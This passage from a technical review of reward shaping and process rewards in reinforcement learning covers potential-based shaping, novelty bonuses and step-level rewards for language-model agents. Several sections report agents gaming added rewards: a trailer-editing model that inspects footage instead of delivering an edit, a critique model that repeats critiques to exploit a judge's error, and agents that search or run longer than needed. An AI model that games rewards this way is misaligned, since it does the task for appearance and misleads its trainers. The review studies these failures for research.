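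*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares the true goal of collecting chests with a proxy that also rewards collecting keys. In most mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests, the two goals favour nearly the same behaviour. With 10 keys and 3 chests, the proxy favours long detours. An agent trained only on the first kind of maze can score well with either goal, so the task reward gives it little reason to learn the true goal instead of the proxy.

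The usual reply is to train on tasks where the two goals lead to different behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) supports this with CoinRun, a game in which the agent must collect a coin while avoiding enemies. When the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, the agent learned to run to the end and typically ignored a coin placed in the middle. When training varied the coin's position across just the last fifth of the level, the agent learned to collect coins anywhere.

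The same remedy should help with keys, but the incentive to skip spare keys may be weak. In a maze with spare keys, a ten-step detour before opening a chest lowers that chest's discounted value only from 1 to 0.90 at a discount factor of 0.99. The designer also has to know what to vary. The coin's position is an obvious choice in CoinRun, but few people would think to vary the ratio of keys to chests before seeing the agent hoard keys.

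Learned rewards have the same weakness. If a search for the optimal reward used only mazes with plenty of chests, it might well select a bonus for keys, because the bonus would speed up learning in every maze it tried. The agent would then be explicitly rewarded for hoarding keys in other mazes.

CANOPY's 90 tasks don't settle this question either. The trained model did worse on the challenge tasks than on the normal ones, but the original model did too, so the gap may only reflect the difficulty of those tasks. AppWorld's tests check the final state of the applications, so an agent that gathered information it didn't need would still earn the full reward, provided the extra steps changed nothing and it finished in time.

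## Does a guarantee about the best policy protect an agent that is still learning?

A theorem guarantees that adding a potential-based reward does not change which policy is best. Neither learned rewards nor outcome-only training has a comparable theorem. But training usually stops before the agent finds the best policy, so an agent can spend its whole training pursuing a potential-based reward at the task's expense without contradicting the theorem. On current evidence, the guarantee gives little protection to an agent with an ordinary training budget.

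The guarantee covers more than the best policy. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* notes that even an inaccurate potential keeps all policies in the same order, provided it is zero when an episode ends. An agent that knew every policy's return would therefore never prefer a worse policy because of the shaping. But a learning agent has only rough estimates of these returns, and a shaping reward affects those estimates sooner than the later rewards that cancel it.

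*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* recommends using potentials for all feedback from language models, but acknowledges that a bad potential can slow learning "arbitrarily" and steer exploration away from useful places. Its pilot experiment ran without the shaping reward to save computation, so it provides no evidence on whether a language model's potential speeds up or slows learning.

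### Shaping as a set of starting guesses

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explained how a potential can help or mislead a learner. Many algorithms keep an estimate Q(s, a), called a Q-value, of the return the agent will get if it takes action a in state s. After each step, the algorithm known as Q-learning moves the estimate by a fraction α of its error, which is

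r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Suppose one agent receives shaping rewards from a potential Φ and starts with every estimate at zero. Another receives no shaping rewards but starts with an estimate of Φ(s) for every action in state s. If both take the same step, the unshaped agent's error contains an extra γΦ(s′) from its estimate of the next state and an extra −Φ(s) from its estimate of the current one. These terms add up to the shaping reward that the other agent receives, so both agents make the same update and their estimates always differ by Φ(s).

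That difference is the same for every action in a state, so it doesn't affect which action looks best. If the agents choose actions by comparing Q-values, as almost all do, they behave identically. A potential therefore works like a set of initial guesses about how good each state is. Experience eventually corrects these guesses, but it can take a long time.

For example, suppose a designer gives a potential of 5 to a dead end where the agent can stand still for no reward. With α at 0.1 and γ at 0.99, each step of standing still lowers the agent's estimate of that action's value by 0.1%. Even if the agent correctly values walking to the goal at 0.904, it will stand there for about 1,700 steps before its estimate for standing still falls below that. With a potential of 50, it will take about 4,000 steps.

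A potential can also keep the agent from finding the goal. If the agent's initial estimates are too low, an action that turns out slightly better than expected keeps looking like the best choice, and the agent has little reason to try others. Wiewiora warns that the time needed to reach the goal may then grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If the estimates are too high, every action turns out worse than expected, and the agent moves on to untried ones. In a deterministic environment, the time then grows only polynomially.

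Even a perfect potential doesn't guarantee fast learning. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, set each state's potential to its true value under the best policy. With this shaping, the reward is zero for every optimal action and negative for every other, so the agent only has to find the actions that give zero. In a 25-by-25 grid, agents whose Q-values started at 1 or −1 hadn't learned a stable route after 100,000 steps. Agents that started at zero learned quickly but took much longer to settle, and starting slightly below the value of the optimal actions worked best.

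Their remedy compensates for badly chosen starting values by adding a constant to the potential of every state except those that end the episode. This doesn't change which of the other states the potential favours. But the potential must still be zero at the end, so the agent gains or loses the whole constant on the final step. If the starting value is −1 and ordinary steps have no reward, the correction raises the potential by 1, and the agent then receives an extra reward of −1 at every ending, including the goal. If the starting value is 1, the agent receives an extra reward of 1 at every ending, including the bad ones. The best policy is unchanged either way, but the agent may spend a long time avoiding the goal in the first case or ending its episodes early in the second.

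Wiewiora's proof assumes that the agent stores a separate estimate for each state and action. In a neural network, an update for one state also changes the estimates for others, so the match is no longer exact. Müller and Kudenko add that the match fails if the potential changes during training. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions "unrealistically strict" and cites later work in which certain kinds of shaping provably speed up agents that plan with a learned model.

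### Novelty bonuses in *Montezuma's Revenge*

Potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM) and Generalized Reward Matching (GRM) convert novelty bonuses into a form that leaves the best policy unchanged. Forbes and colleagues had found in small environments that these conversions could stop a bonus from displacing the task and sometimes sped up learning. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) then tested both methods on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where agents need a bonus to score consistently. The tests used the RND bonus, which is known to make agents in this game linger beside deadly skulls because such encounters are rare and therefore novel.

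Every earlier conversion did worse than the unconverted bonus. PBIM never scored a point, because its correction on the last step grows with the length of the episode. Episodes could last 4,500 steps, which at a discount factor of 0.99 multiplies the correction by more than 10¹⁹. Forbes and colleagues saw penalties of about this size during training. The agents soon chose to stand still with a probability of almost 1. PBIM had previously worked in episodes of at most 640 steps.

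GRM can subtract each bonus sooner. In single trial runs, shorter delays worked better, and a delay of one step worked best. With that delay, the agent receives each bonus minus the previous bonus, slightly enlarged, so steady novelty adds almost nothing to its reward. Two versions of GRM, run ten times each, scored significantly lower than plain RND, which was run 20 times.

Policy-Invariant Explicit Shaping (PIES) is a simpler method that reduces the weight on the bonus to zero during training. In this test, the weight reached zero by halfway through. The agent did well at first, but as the weight approached zero and the guarantee began to apply, its score fell rapidly and never recovered.

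The new method, Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping (ADOPS), changes the bonus only where it would alter the agent's preferences. Suppose the current policy expects 0.90 in task reward and 0.50 in bonuses, for a total of 1.40:

| Action | Task reward | Bonuses | Total | Change made by ADOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse for the task, very novel | 0.85 | 0.70 | 1.55 | Lowers the total to just under 1.40 |
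| Worse for the task, slightly novel | 0.85 | 0.52 | 1.37 | None |
| Better for the task, familiar | 0.95 | 0.30 | 1.25 | Raises the total to 1.40 |

An agent's actions can therefore still affect the total bonus it collects, which is impossible under PBIM and GRM. Because the agent's estimates are poor at the start of training, Forbes and colleagues also tested a version called ADOPES, which leaves the bonus unchanged at first and gradually introduces the corrections.

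All versions of ADOPS had higher average scores than plain RND, and ADOPES had the highest. Its advantage over RND was statistically significant (p = 0.038), but this is modest evidence given the many comparisons made on a single game. Its advantage over PIES was much clearer. ADOPES, the most successful method, thus gave the agent an unprotected bonus early on and enforced the guarantee only later.

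### Three bonuses in MiniGrid

*Montezuma's Revenge* is poorly suited to measuring how much a bonus distracts an agent, because an agent learns so little there without one. In *Minding Motivation*, Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025) therefore chose maps from MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds, most of which an agent can learn without a bonus. The agent sees only nearby squares and receives a reward at the end of a successful episode, which is larger if it finishes sooner.

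The experiments tested a count bonus for rarely visited states, an entropy bonus and the curiosity bonus ICM, each with and without GRM. Each agent was trained ten times on each map.

| Map | No bonus | Unconverted bonus | Bonus with GRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small room with a locked door | Learned in 8 of 10 runs | Count bonus learned fastest; entropy succeeded in 8 of 10 | Reached the highest reward later |
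| Empty room | Learned quickly | Slightly faster with count and entropy | Similar or better reward |
| Four connected rooms | Higher average reward than most agents with a bonus | Lower reward with all three | Lower reward with count and curiosity |
| Red door, then blue door | Learned in 8 of 10 runs | Count and curiosity succeeded in all 10; entropy did poorly | Curiosity succeeded in all 10; count and entropy in 7 |
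| Large room with a locked door | Never learned | Count succeeded in 4 of 10; the others never learned | Count succeeded in 6 of 10; the others never learned |

The results on the four-room map meet the definition of dominance, since the same learner earned more task reward with no bonus than with any of the three unconverted bonuses. The bonuses didn't even make the agents explore more of that map. GRM removed the loss of task reward for the entropy bonus and reduced the time that curious agents spent wandering. With the count bonus, however, the GRM agent hardly visited the area around the goal in the layout examined.

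On the map with two doors, GRM corrected the entropy bonus's failure but made the count bonus less reliable. Without GRM, an agent with the entropy bonus learned to open the red door and then ignored the blue one. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues suggest that it avoided the blue door because opening it could lead to either success or failure.

The researchers let the trained agents play for 5,000 steps and recorded how often each agent stood on each square. They then added up the differences between these frequencies and those of the agent with no bonus, so that identical patterns score 0 and patterns with no overlap score 2. GRM brought behaviour closer to that of the agent with no bonus in only 5 of 12 comparisons. The average difference was 0.59 without GRM and 0.60 with it.

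An agent that behaves differently isn't necessarily worse. In the empty room, the agent with both the entropy bonus and GRM had a difference score of 0.78 but learned the best route, while the agent with no bonus sometimes took routes with unnecessary turns. Some of these differences may also be due to chance, because Villalobos-Arias and colleagues don't report how much two agents trained without a bonus differ from each other.

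The paper concludes that a theoretical guarantee may not be enough when there isn't time to reach the best policy. Its settings imply about 2 million frames of training per run, though it also gives figures of 10 and 20 million. The study it was based on used 40 million. The researchers also tuned the weights separately, and on the four-room map the count bonus had a weight of 1 without GRM and 0.05 with it. That comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of the conversion.

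### Learning as the decision problem

*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) extends the theory to cover the learning period. In a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, or BAMDP, the state includes the agent's current situation and everything it has observed so far. A learning algorithm is then a policy for this larger problem, and its return reflects any reward it misses while exploring.

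In one example, a caterpillar hatches on a weed, where each meal gives a reward of 21. Moving to or from a nearby bush gives a reward of −5. There is a 10% chance that meals at the bush are worth 150, and otherwise they are worth nothing. With a discount factor of 0.95, staying on the weed is worth 420, while trying the bush and returning if it is empty is worth 600. But many standard algorithms evaluate a policy as if the agent would keep following it regardless of what it found. On that assumption, going to the bush is worth only 280, so the caterpillar never tries it. An exploration bonus can correct this mistake.

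Lidayan and colleagues split the value of being in state s with history h into two parts:

V(s, h) = V(s, h₀) + [V(s, h) − V(s, h₀)]

Here h₀ is the agent's initial knowledge. V(s, h₀) is the value of opportunity, which is what the situation would be worth if the agent had learned nothing. The part in brackets is the value of information, which is how much more the agent can earn because of what it has observed. Rewarding a soccer robot for being near the ball signals opportunity, while a novelty bonus signals information. An added reward misleads the agent when it matches these values poorly. For example, a noisy television keeps producing new observations that don't help the agent earn more, so they have no value as information.

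A potential can also measure information if it depends on the history. Lidayan and colleagues prove that an added reward of the form γΦ(h′) − Φ(h), where h′ is the history after the next step, leaves the best learning algorithm unchanged. They also prove that no other form does so in every problem. They object to PBIM's subtraction at the end of each episode because what the agent has learned remains useful afterwards.

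This guarantee covers the reward an agent earns while learning, but only if the agent uses the best learning algorithm. It is therefore most useful in meta-learning, where an outer algorithm trains the learner over many tasks. If the outer algorithm stops before finding the best learner, the guarantee doesn't apply to the learner it produces.

The paper also limits how badly a less capable learner can do. If a learner maximizes the shaped return over only the next k steps, it loses at most

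2γᵏ [Φ_max + R_max γ / (1 − γ)]

where Φ_max and R_max are the largest sizes of the potential and the task reward. With both at 1 and γ at 0.99, the limit is about 73 for k = 100 and 1.3 for k = 500. Only a hundredth of it comes from the potential, and the rest comes from the learner's short planning horizon. But a beginner is rarely close to optimal even over 100 steps, so the limit doesn't apply to it.

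#### The bandit experiment

To test the theorem, Lidayan and colleagues trained a small neural network to play a game with two levers, one paying out 10% of the time and the other 90%. The network had ten pulls to find and use the better lever, and the levers' positions varied between games. At first it switched levers too often, so they added a reward to encourage it to stick with the first lever that paid out.

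When this reward equalled the number of times the network had pulled that lever, the network learned to stick with it too persistently. If a player pulls levers at random until one pays out, the lever that pays out is the bad one 10% of the time, and the reward encourages the player to keep pulling it. With the same number as a potential instead, the network learned faster than it did without an added reward and still reached the best strategy.

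#### Potentials that only rise

In ordinary training, where one agent learns one task, a potential that depends on history can still favour the wrong policy because it needn't return to zero at the end of an episode. Lidayan and colleagues prove that this problem eventually disappears if the potential never falls and has an upper limit. Suppose the potential is 0.01 for each room the agent has ever visited in a 100-room building. It can never exceed 1, and once the agent has visited 99 rooms, no policy can gain more than another 0.01 from it. The distortion therefore eventually falls below any level the designer chooses, but the theorem puts no limit on how long this takes.

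They tried this in Mountain Car, in which a car in a valley must reach the top of a hill. Its engine is too weak to drive straight up, so it has to build up speed by first climbing the opposite slope. Each step has a reward of −1, and an episode lasts at most 200 steps. They used the car's distance from the bottom of the valley in three ways:

- As a direct reward, it made the car explore further at first, but the car eventually learned to avoid the goal and collect more of the bonus.
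- As an ordinary potential, it left the best policy unchanged but didn't help the car learn, possibly because the car lost the reward whenever it rolled back.
- With the greatest distance reached so far as the potential, the car learned to reach the goal sooner and didn't avoid it.

In one small task, the comparison shows that two potentials based on the same measurement can both protect the task in the long run but differ greatly in how much they help. Lidayan and colleagues averaged ten runs for each version. They note that the direct reward can be harmful at some scales, while the rising potential is safe at any scale.

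Converting a curiosity bonus is harder because prediction error goes up and down. The conversion uses two potentials: a state's unfamiliarity according to a fixed model, and the best accuracy the agent's own model has reached. In an eight-state version of the television problem, the original bonus led the agent to watch television, while the converted bonus helped it find the task reward sooner than with no bonus.

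### What would settle the disagreement

To settle the question, researchers would train the same learner with no bonus, with the ordinary bonus and with each conversion, using the same number of steps and equal effort tuning the weights. They would include some tasks that the agent can learn without a bonus and some that it can't. They would record task return throughout training, and keep training well past the usual stopping point. If a conversion protects an agent that is still learning, its task return should match or exceed that of the agent with no bonus at every stage. If it protects only the final policy, the agent may fall behind early and catch up later.

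Experiments should also include deliberately misleading potentials, since a guarantee that holds for any potential matters most when the designer has chosen a bad one. To interpret changes in behaviour, researchers would need tasks with known best routes and a measure of how much agents trained without a bonus differ by chance. The *Montezuma's Revenge* tests lack a useful comparison without a bonus, and the MiniGrid study stopped early and changed some weights along with the conversion.

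## When do intermediate rewards help, and when do they take over?

Process rewards for language-model agents rarely come with a guarantee that they leave the best policy unchanged. Even SWE-MILE, whose milestone rewards are modeled on a potential function, departs from the potential-based shaping theorem in several ways. The case for rewarding an agent's individual steps therefore rests on empirical results, which are mixed, sometimes within a single training run. Current evidence suggests that step-level rewards are worth the risk mainly when the final outcome is a poor guide to which steps were good. Even then, the designer has to keep the agent from collecting these rewards instead of finishing the task.

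### A model that edits film trailers

The most direct test, published in October 2026, is by Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*. From 49 films and their released trailers, they built 716 training tasks and 81 validation tasks. The validation tasks came from six films that the model never saw in training. There were four types of task:

- Content Selection: choose the shots that belong in a stretch of the trailer.
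- Narrative Sequencing: put a set of shots in order.
- Rough Cut: decide where each shot starts and ends.
- Fine Cut: add dialogue, music and transitions, then render the result.

The agent inspects footage and runs commands for up to 100 turns, and must write its answer to a file. It receives no reward without a valid file. The outcome reward is between 0 and 1. For the first two types, a program compares the answer with the real trailer. Rough Cut combines this kind of comparison with grades from a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Fine Cut uses only the model's grades.

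A separate judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, supplied the process reward. It gave a turn +1 for relevant new information, a verified correction or a real improvement to the edit, −1 for an error or pointless repetition, and 0 for routine work. Training used the average of three of its scores. With separate judges, the agent is less likely to raise both rewards by exploiting one model's quirks, although both judges are Gemini models and may share some quirks.

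The advantage of turn t in run i was

A_{i,t} = A_i(outcome) + λ A_{i,t}(process)

The outcome part compares the run with seven others on the same task. The process part compares the turn with turns at the same position in those runs. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B for 50 updates in each of three setups: with the outcome reward alone, with λ fixed at 0.5, and with λ at 0.5 for 20 updates and then falling to zero by update 30.

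| | Before training | Outcome only | Fixed process weight | Decaying process weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content Selection | 0.657 | 0.821 | 0.482 | 0.804 |
| Narrative Sequencing | 0.303 | 0.500 | about 0.46 | 0.552 |
| Rough Cut | 0.205 | 0.356 | 0.276 | 0.348 |
| Fine Cut | 0.152 | 0.201 | 0.239 | 0.293 |
| All tasks | 0.284 | 0.413 | 0.334 | 0.447 |
| Runs cut off before finishing | 1.5% | 0.3% | 44.1% | 6.2% |
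| Average turns per run | 41.7 | 45.1 | 82.4 | 56.9 |

The fixed weight is a clear case of dominance, since the same model earned more task reward without the process reward. With the fixed weight, the model scored 0.482 on Content Selection, which was worse than before training and almost exactly the 0.478 an agent would get by selecting every available shot.

With the fixed weight, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell after about update 30. The model made three times as many tool calls as the model trained on outcomes alone, and often used up its budget before writing an answer. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model first learned useful habits from the process reward, such as looking at the footage, and later overused them.

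The judge's rules may have contributed. Suppose that at turn 30, seven of eight runs look at new footage and score +1, while the eighth writes its answer file and scores 0 because the judge treats this as routine. Writing the answer then has a process advantage of −2.5, or −1.2 after weighting. If half the runs succeed equally well, each successful run gets an outcome advantage of only 0.9. The combined advantage is negative even if the eighth run succeeds, so training would make writing the answer at that point less likely. Zhao and colleagues don't test this explanation, and the judge might instead count a finished answer as progress.

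With the decaying weight, the model kept many of the rewarded habits after the reward was gone. It viewed 130 images per run, compared with 84 under outcome-only training, and wrote longer reasoning.

Zhao and colleagues also tried supervising every token, without any reward, by training the model to match a frozen copy of itself that had extra information. When the copy was given the reference answers, the overall score was 0.277, about the same as before training. When it was given another model's suggestion for each turn, the score fell to 0.044 and runs lasted only 12 turns on average. These results show that more detailed supervision doesn't guarantee better learning, although the comparison with the other methods is uneven because these versions used one attempt per task instead of eight.

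### Why the longest task gained most

The decaying weight raised the overall score by 0.034 compared with outcome-only training. Fine Cut, whose score rose by 45%, accounts for about 0.030 of that gain. Narrative Sequencing improved by 10%, while Content Selection and Rough Cut got slightly worse. Under outcome-only training, Fine Cut runs averaged 65 turns, and the other types averaged between 32 and 38.

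Outcome-only GRPO gives the good and bad turns in a run the same credit, except where several runs share an opening. A process reward should therefore help most when runs contain both good and bad turns.

To see how often this happens, Zhao and colleagues had the process judge label every turn in a set of runs by the untrained model. On Fine Cut, it labelled 17% of turns good and 36% bad, compared with 55% and 9% on Content Selection. For each run they also calculated

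2 × min(good turns, bad turns) / (good turns + bad turns)

which is 0 if all the turns that aren't neutral are of one kind, and 1 if they are evenly split. The average was 0.65 on Fine Cut and between 0.30 and 0.39 on the other types.

This may explain Fine Cut's larger gain, but the evidence is a comparison of only four task types, with labels from the same judge that supplied the reward. Fine Cut also differs from the other three in that it has no programmatic check on quality and much of its work concerns sound. The process judge had no access to the audio and had to abstain when a verdict required listening. The useful credit may therefore have come more from turns with visible errors, such as failed commands, than from how the edit sounded.

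Length may also explain why the fixed weight did not hurt Fine Cut. Its runs were already near the limit, so the process reward had little room to prolong them. With the fixed weight, runs averaged between 70 and 85 turns on every type of task. That was at least twice as long as under outcome-only training for the three shorter types, but only 30% longer for Fine Cut, whose runs were slightly shorter than before training.

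Outcome-only training might have narrowed the gap on Fine Cut if it had used more attempts per task. Zhao and colleagues used eight, and CANOPY's outcome-only training did much worse with eight than with 32.

### The timing of the process reward

The fixed and decaying versions used the same model, judge and tasks, and the same weight for the first 20 updates. The fixed version's final score was 0.334 and the decaying version's was 0.447, which is good evidence that reducing a process reward's weight during training can prevent it from taking over.

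The result is weaker evidence for this particular schedule. Zhao and colleagues chose the decay window after seeing the training curves of the fixed-weight run, so they already knew roughly when the outcome reward would start to fall. A designer with a new task would need a failed run to learn this. They also trained each version only once. They evaluated every model four times on each validation task, but this doesn't measure variation between training runs.

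The decay also reduced the total process reward. The weight fell to 0.36 at update 21 and 0.06 at update 25, so its average over the 50 updates was about 0.22. Without a run at a constant 0.22, nobody can tell whether the model benefited from getting the process reward early or from getting less of it.

Phasing out an added reward can also fail. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, one agent's score collapsed as its novelty bonus faded. The editing model probably avoided this because it could already earn some outcome reward before training, so the outcome reward could sustain its new skills once the process reward was gone.

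### Repeated critiques and needless searches

A process reward can be useful in a short task too, if the outcome is easy to guess. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to compare two responses, write a critique and pick the better one. The outcome reward depends on whether the pick matches a human's, so a random guess is right half the time. Even a strong model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote a flawed critique in 26% of the cases where it picked correctly. This was rare on mathematics problems, because a wrong method seldom produces the right answer.

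Wang and colleagues therefore added a bonus for critiques that made much the same main points as a human's critique of the same responses, as judged by another language model. An earlier version of the bonus counted only how many of the human's points the model covered, and the model listed far too many criticisms. The later version improved the picks at first, but in long training runs the model learned to repeat identical critiques, and its responses became extremely long. The process reward rose while the outcome reward fell, as in video editing. To discourage repetition, Wang and colleagues told the judge to check for it first.

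Their main design also gives the bonus only when the pick is correct. Such a gate doesn't limit repetition among correct picks. The gate's average benefit was small. Across seven benchmarks, the model averaged 63.4% with the gate, 62.8% without it and 61.6% with no process reward. (The paper gives the first average as 64.8%, which doesn't match the seven scores beside it.)

A gate made a more visible difference in *OpenReward* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025). This model also picks the better of two responses. The responses are long and full of facts, so the model can first search Wikipedia, scientific papers and medical literature. It earns a reward for a correct pick and, only if the pick is correct, a smaller reward for using suitable search tools.

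Hu and colleagues tested three changes to this reward:

- With the outcome reward alone, the model avoided searching and relied on direct guesses. They call this "lazy searching" and report a noticeable drop in performance.
- With the tool reward but no gate, the model searched excessively, both in training and in evaluation.
- With the gate in place, doubling the weight on the tool reward from 0.5 to 1 made no statistically significant difference. The average accuracies were 86.9% and 89.6%.

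So the condition on the tool reward mattered more than its size, at least between these two weights. Without that condition, a model that can't tell which response is better can still earn reward by searching. But Hu and colleagues show the first two changes mainly through training curves and don't say by how many points each one reduced accuracy.

### Credit for each passed test

Designers can also reward partial results instead of judging steps. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *T1*, trained an agent to carry out long tasks through a computer's command line, such as finding and repairing a defect in a program. Each task comes with automatic tests, and the reward is

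r = number of tests passed / 20

Under an all-or-nothing reward, most attempts at the harder tasks earned zero even when the agent made progress. Yang and colleagues call the new reward a dense process reward, but the agent receives it only once, at the end of the run. A second network, trained to predict the final reward, determines how much credit each action gets.

They warn that this reward can encourage an agent to prolong its runs to pass more tests. They don't discount later rewards, so extra turns carry no penalty. If 40 more turns bring a 10% chance of passing one more test, continuing adds 0.005 to the expected reward. Under an all-or-nothing reward, an agent with no chance of solving the whole task gains nothing by continuing.

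In experiments with 27-billion-parameter models, runs grew uncontrollably, passing 50 turns even with a length penalty. The main model, with 122 billion parameters, used the test-count reward without a length penalty. Its training runs lengthened from about 10 turns to 21 and then levelled off. Over the same period, its success rate on the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 49.4% to 64.0%, so many of the extra turns were probably useful.

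The finished model still took many turns per task, averaging 94 in one evaluation, compared with 32 before reinforcement learning. On six tasks that it failed, it took between 164 and 473 turns before running out of time.

The reward may not be the main cause of these long runs. In another training run, the software that summarized the agent's earlier work almost always failed. Without those summaries, the agent repeated work it had already finished, and average turns rose from 22 to 30. A length penalty would have targeted the extra turns without fixing the summaries. Yang and colleagues also never changed the reward alone, since their all-or-nothing run used different training tasks and a different starting model. T1 therefore doesn't show how much the test-count reward contributed to the higher success rate or the longer runs.

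### Step rewards learned from outcomes

iStar needs neither a judge of individual steps nor tests for partial progress. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, train a second language model, the reward model, alongside the agent. The reward for taking action a_t after a given history is

r_t = β log [π_reward(a_t | history) / π_old(a_t | history)]

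where π_old is the agent's policy before the latest update, π_reward gives the reward model's probabilities, and β sets the scale. If the reward model makes an action twice as likely as the old policy did, the action's reward is 0.69β. If it makes the action half as likely, the reward is −0.69β.

The reward model learns from pairs of runs at the same task, one with a better outcome. Training adds up the step rewards in each run and pushes the better run's total above the worse one's. Actions that tend to appear in better runs therefore receive higher rewards, even though nobody has labelled individual steps.

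The reward model keeps learning as the agent changes, which the critique experiments suggest is important. When Wang and colleagues froze a model that predicted the process reward, its accuracy fell steadily during training, while a version they kept updating stayed accurate.

iStar then calculates two advantages. One compares the outcome of the whole run with the outcomes of other runs at the same task, and the other compares each step's reward with those of all the steps in that group of runs. The algorithm combines them as

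A(action) = A(run) + α A(step)

where α is the weight on the step advantage. A simpler method would add all the step rewards to the run's outcome reward before calculating a single advantage. But every action in the run would then receive the same credit. Calculating the advantages separately keeps good and bad steps distinct and, as in GDPO, puts both signals on a common scale before weighting.

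Liu and colleagues compared these methods in WebShop, a simulated online shop, and VisualSokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Each result comes from one training run:

| Training signal | WebShop success | VisualSokoban success |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 76.6% | 85.9% |
| Step and outcome rewards added first | 81.3% | 88.3% |
| Step and outcome advantages combined | 89.1% | 93.0% |

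The gain over outcome-only training held up when averaged over three runs. Success rose from 77.4% to 86.5% in WebShop and from 86.3% to 91.7% in VisualSokoban. Episodes also became shorter as success rates rose, whereas the fixed process weight in video editing had made them longer.

Liu and colleagues conclude from the comparison that step credit should depend on final success. But iStar's formula doesn't make step credit conditional on success. With α at 1, an action with a step advantage of 2 in a run with an advantage of −1 gets a total of +1, so training still reinforces it. A better explanation for iStar's safety is that its step rewards come from comparing outcomes. If a habit such as endless searching stops leading to better outcomes, the reward model can learn to stop rewarding it.

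That protection is only as good as the outcome reward. In SOTOPIA, where agents hold conversations in pursuit of private goals, a language model grades how well each agent met its goal, and the step rewards will tend to reproduce any bias in those grades. The gains there were also smaller. In the hard scenarios, the better of the two base models improved on GRPO by 0.14 points on a ten-point scale when talking to itself and by 0.48 when talking to GPT-4o. (The paper misreports these as gains of 14% and 48%.)

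### Task length, judge quality or schedule?

Task length probably matters because the outcome of a long run is weak evidence about how good each part of the work was. Length is a plausible reason why step-level credit helped Fine Cut, and SWE-MILE's milestones also improved agents that took many actions per task. The outcome is also weak evidence when the answer is easy to guess, so a process reward can help even in a task with a single response, as it did for the critique-writing model.

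Judge quality explains some of the failures. The repeated critiques exploited an error in how the judge measured similarity, and a better judge would have prevented them. Judges can also be surprisingly inaccurate. Wang and colleagues asked language models whether 49 critiques were sound. GPT-5 mini agreed with human labels 49% of the time when it judged a critique directly, and 86% when it compared the critique's main points with a human's. Zhao and colleagues don't report their process judge's accuracy.

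An accurate judge wouldn't have solved every problem, though. OpenReward's model searched too much when it earned credit for suitable searches regardless of the final pick. The video-editing judge may also have been right that each extra inspection revealed something new, but the agent still failed if it never delivered an edit. In such cases the designer has to limit the intermediate reward by reducing its weight over time or making it depend on the outcome.

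To separate the three explanations, researchers could train the same model on Fine Cut tasks with 3, 10 or 30 shots. At each length, they would compare an accurate process judge, checked against human labels, with one that makes random errors and one that consistently overrates inspection. They would test each judge with a constant weight of 0.5, a constant weight of 0.22 and a weight that decays from 0.5 to zero over a window chosen in advance on other films. Adding an outcome-only version at each length gives 30 combinations, or 90 training runs if each is repeated three times.

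If length matters most, the gain over outcome-only training should grow with the number of shots with either judge. If judge quality matters most, a constant weight should be safe with the accurate judge and harmful with the biased one. If timing matters, the decaying weight should do better than the constant 0.22, which gives the same average weight. Researchers could then repeat the worst case, changing only the judge's rules so that submitting a finished edit earns +1. This would test whether the model kept working because finishing earned it too little.

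## Do conflicting gradients explain the harm from auxiliary losses?

Unlike an entropy bonus, an auxiliary loss leaves the reward unchanged and can hurt the policy only through the network parameters they share. This makes it the hardest to notice of the three ways an added objective can come to dominate the task objective.

Only limited evidence supports the usual explanation, which is that the gradients of the auxiliary and task losses conflict, so a step that reduces the auxiliary loss makes the policy worse. The size of the auxiliary updates and the relevance of what the agent learns from them account for more of the documented harm, although no experiment has yet separated the three explanations.

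### Learning to change pixels

Auxiliary losses became popular in deep reinforcement learning with UNREAL, an agent that Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016) described in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*. It adds three losses to that of A3C, a standard algorithm of the time:

L = L_A3C + λ_VR L_VR + λ_PC L_PC + λ_RP L_RP

- L_VR (value replay) trains the agent's estimates of future reward again on stored experience.
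- L_PC (pixel control) trains extra policies to change the pixels in each part of the image as much as possible.
- L_RP (reward prediction) trains the network to guess from three frames whether the next reward will be positive, negative or zero.

The agent never acts on the pixel-control policies. They affect its play only through the layers they share with the game-playing policy, and layers that can predict how to change the image are likely to represent objects and movement. In a set of three-dimensional mazes, UNREAL averaged 87% of an expert human's score, compared with 54% for A3C alone, and learned about ten times as fast.

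The same sharing creates a risk. *Dealing with Sparse Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that if the pixel-control loss is too large, the shared layers may favour whatever changes the most pixels. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) describes a similar problem with losses that train a network to reconstruct its input. If what matters for the task fills only a small part of the image, the network may learn to preserve the background instead. The survey adds that no theory guarantees that an auxiliary task helps the main one.

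### When a step makes the policy worse

Suppose a network has two shared parameters. The policy's loss has the gradient (1, 0), and the auxiliary loss has the gradient (−0.6, 0.8). Both gradients have length 1. Their cosine similarity is −0.6, on a scale from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction).

A training step of size η moves the parameters by −η(1 − 0.6λ, 0.8λ). If the step is small, the policy's loss changes by

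−η(1 − 0.6λ)

When λ is 1, the policy's loss still falls, but only 40% as fast as it would without the auxiliary loss. Once λ exceeds 1/0.6, or about 1.67, the step increases the policy's loss.

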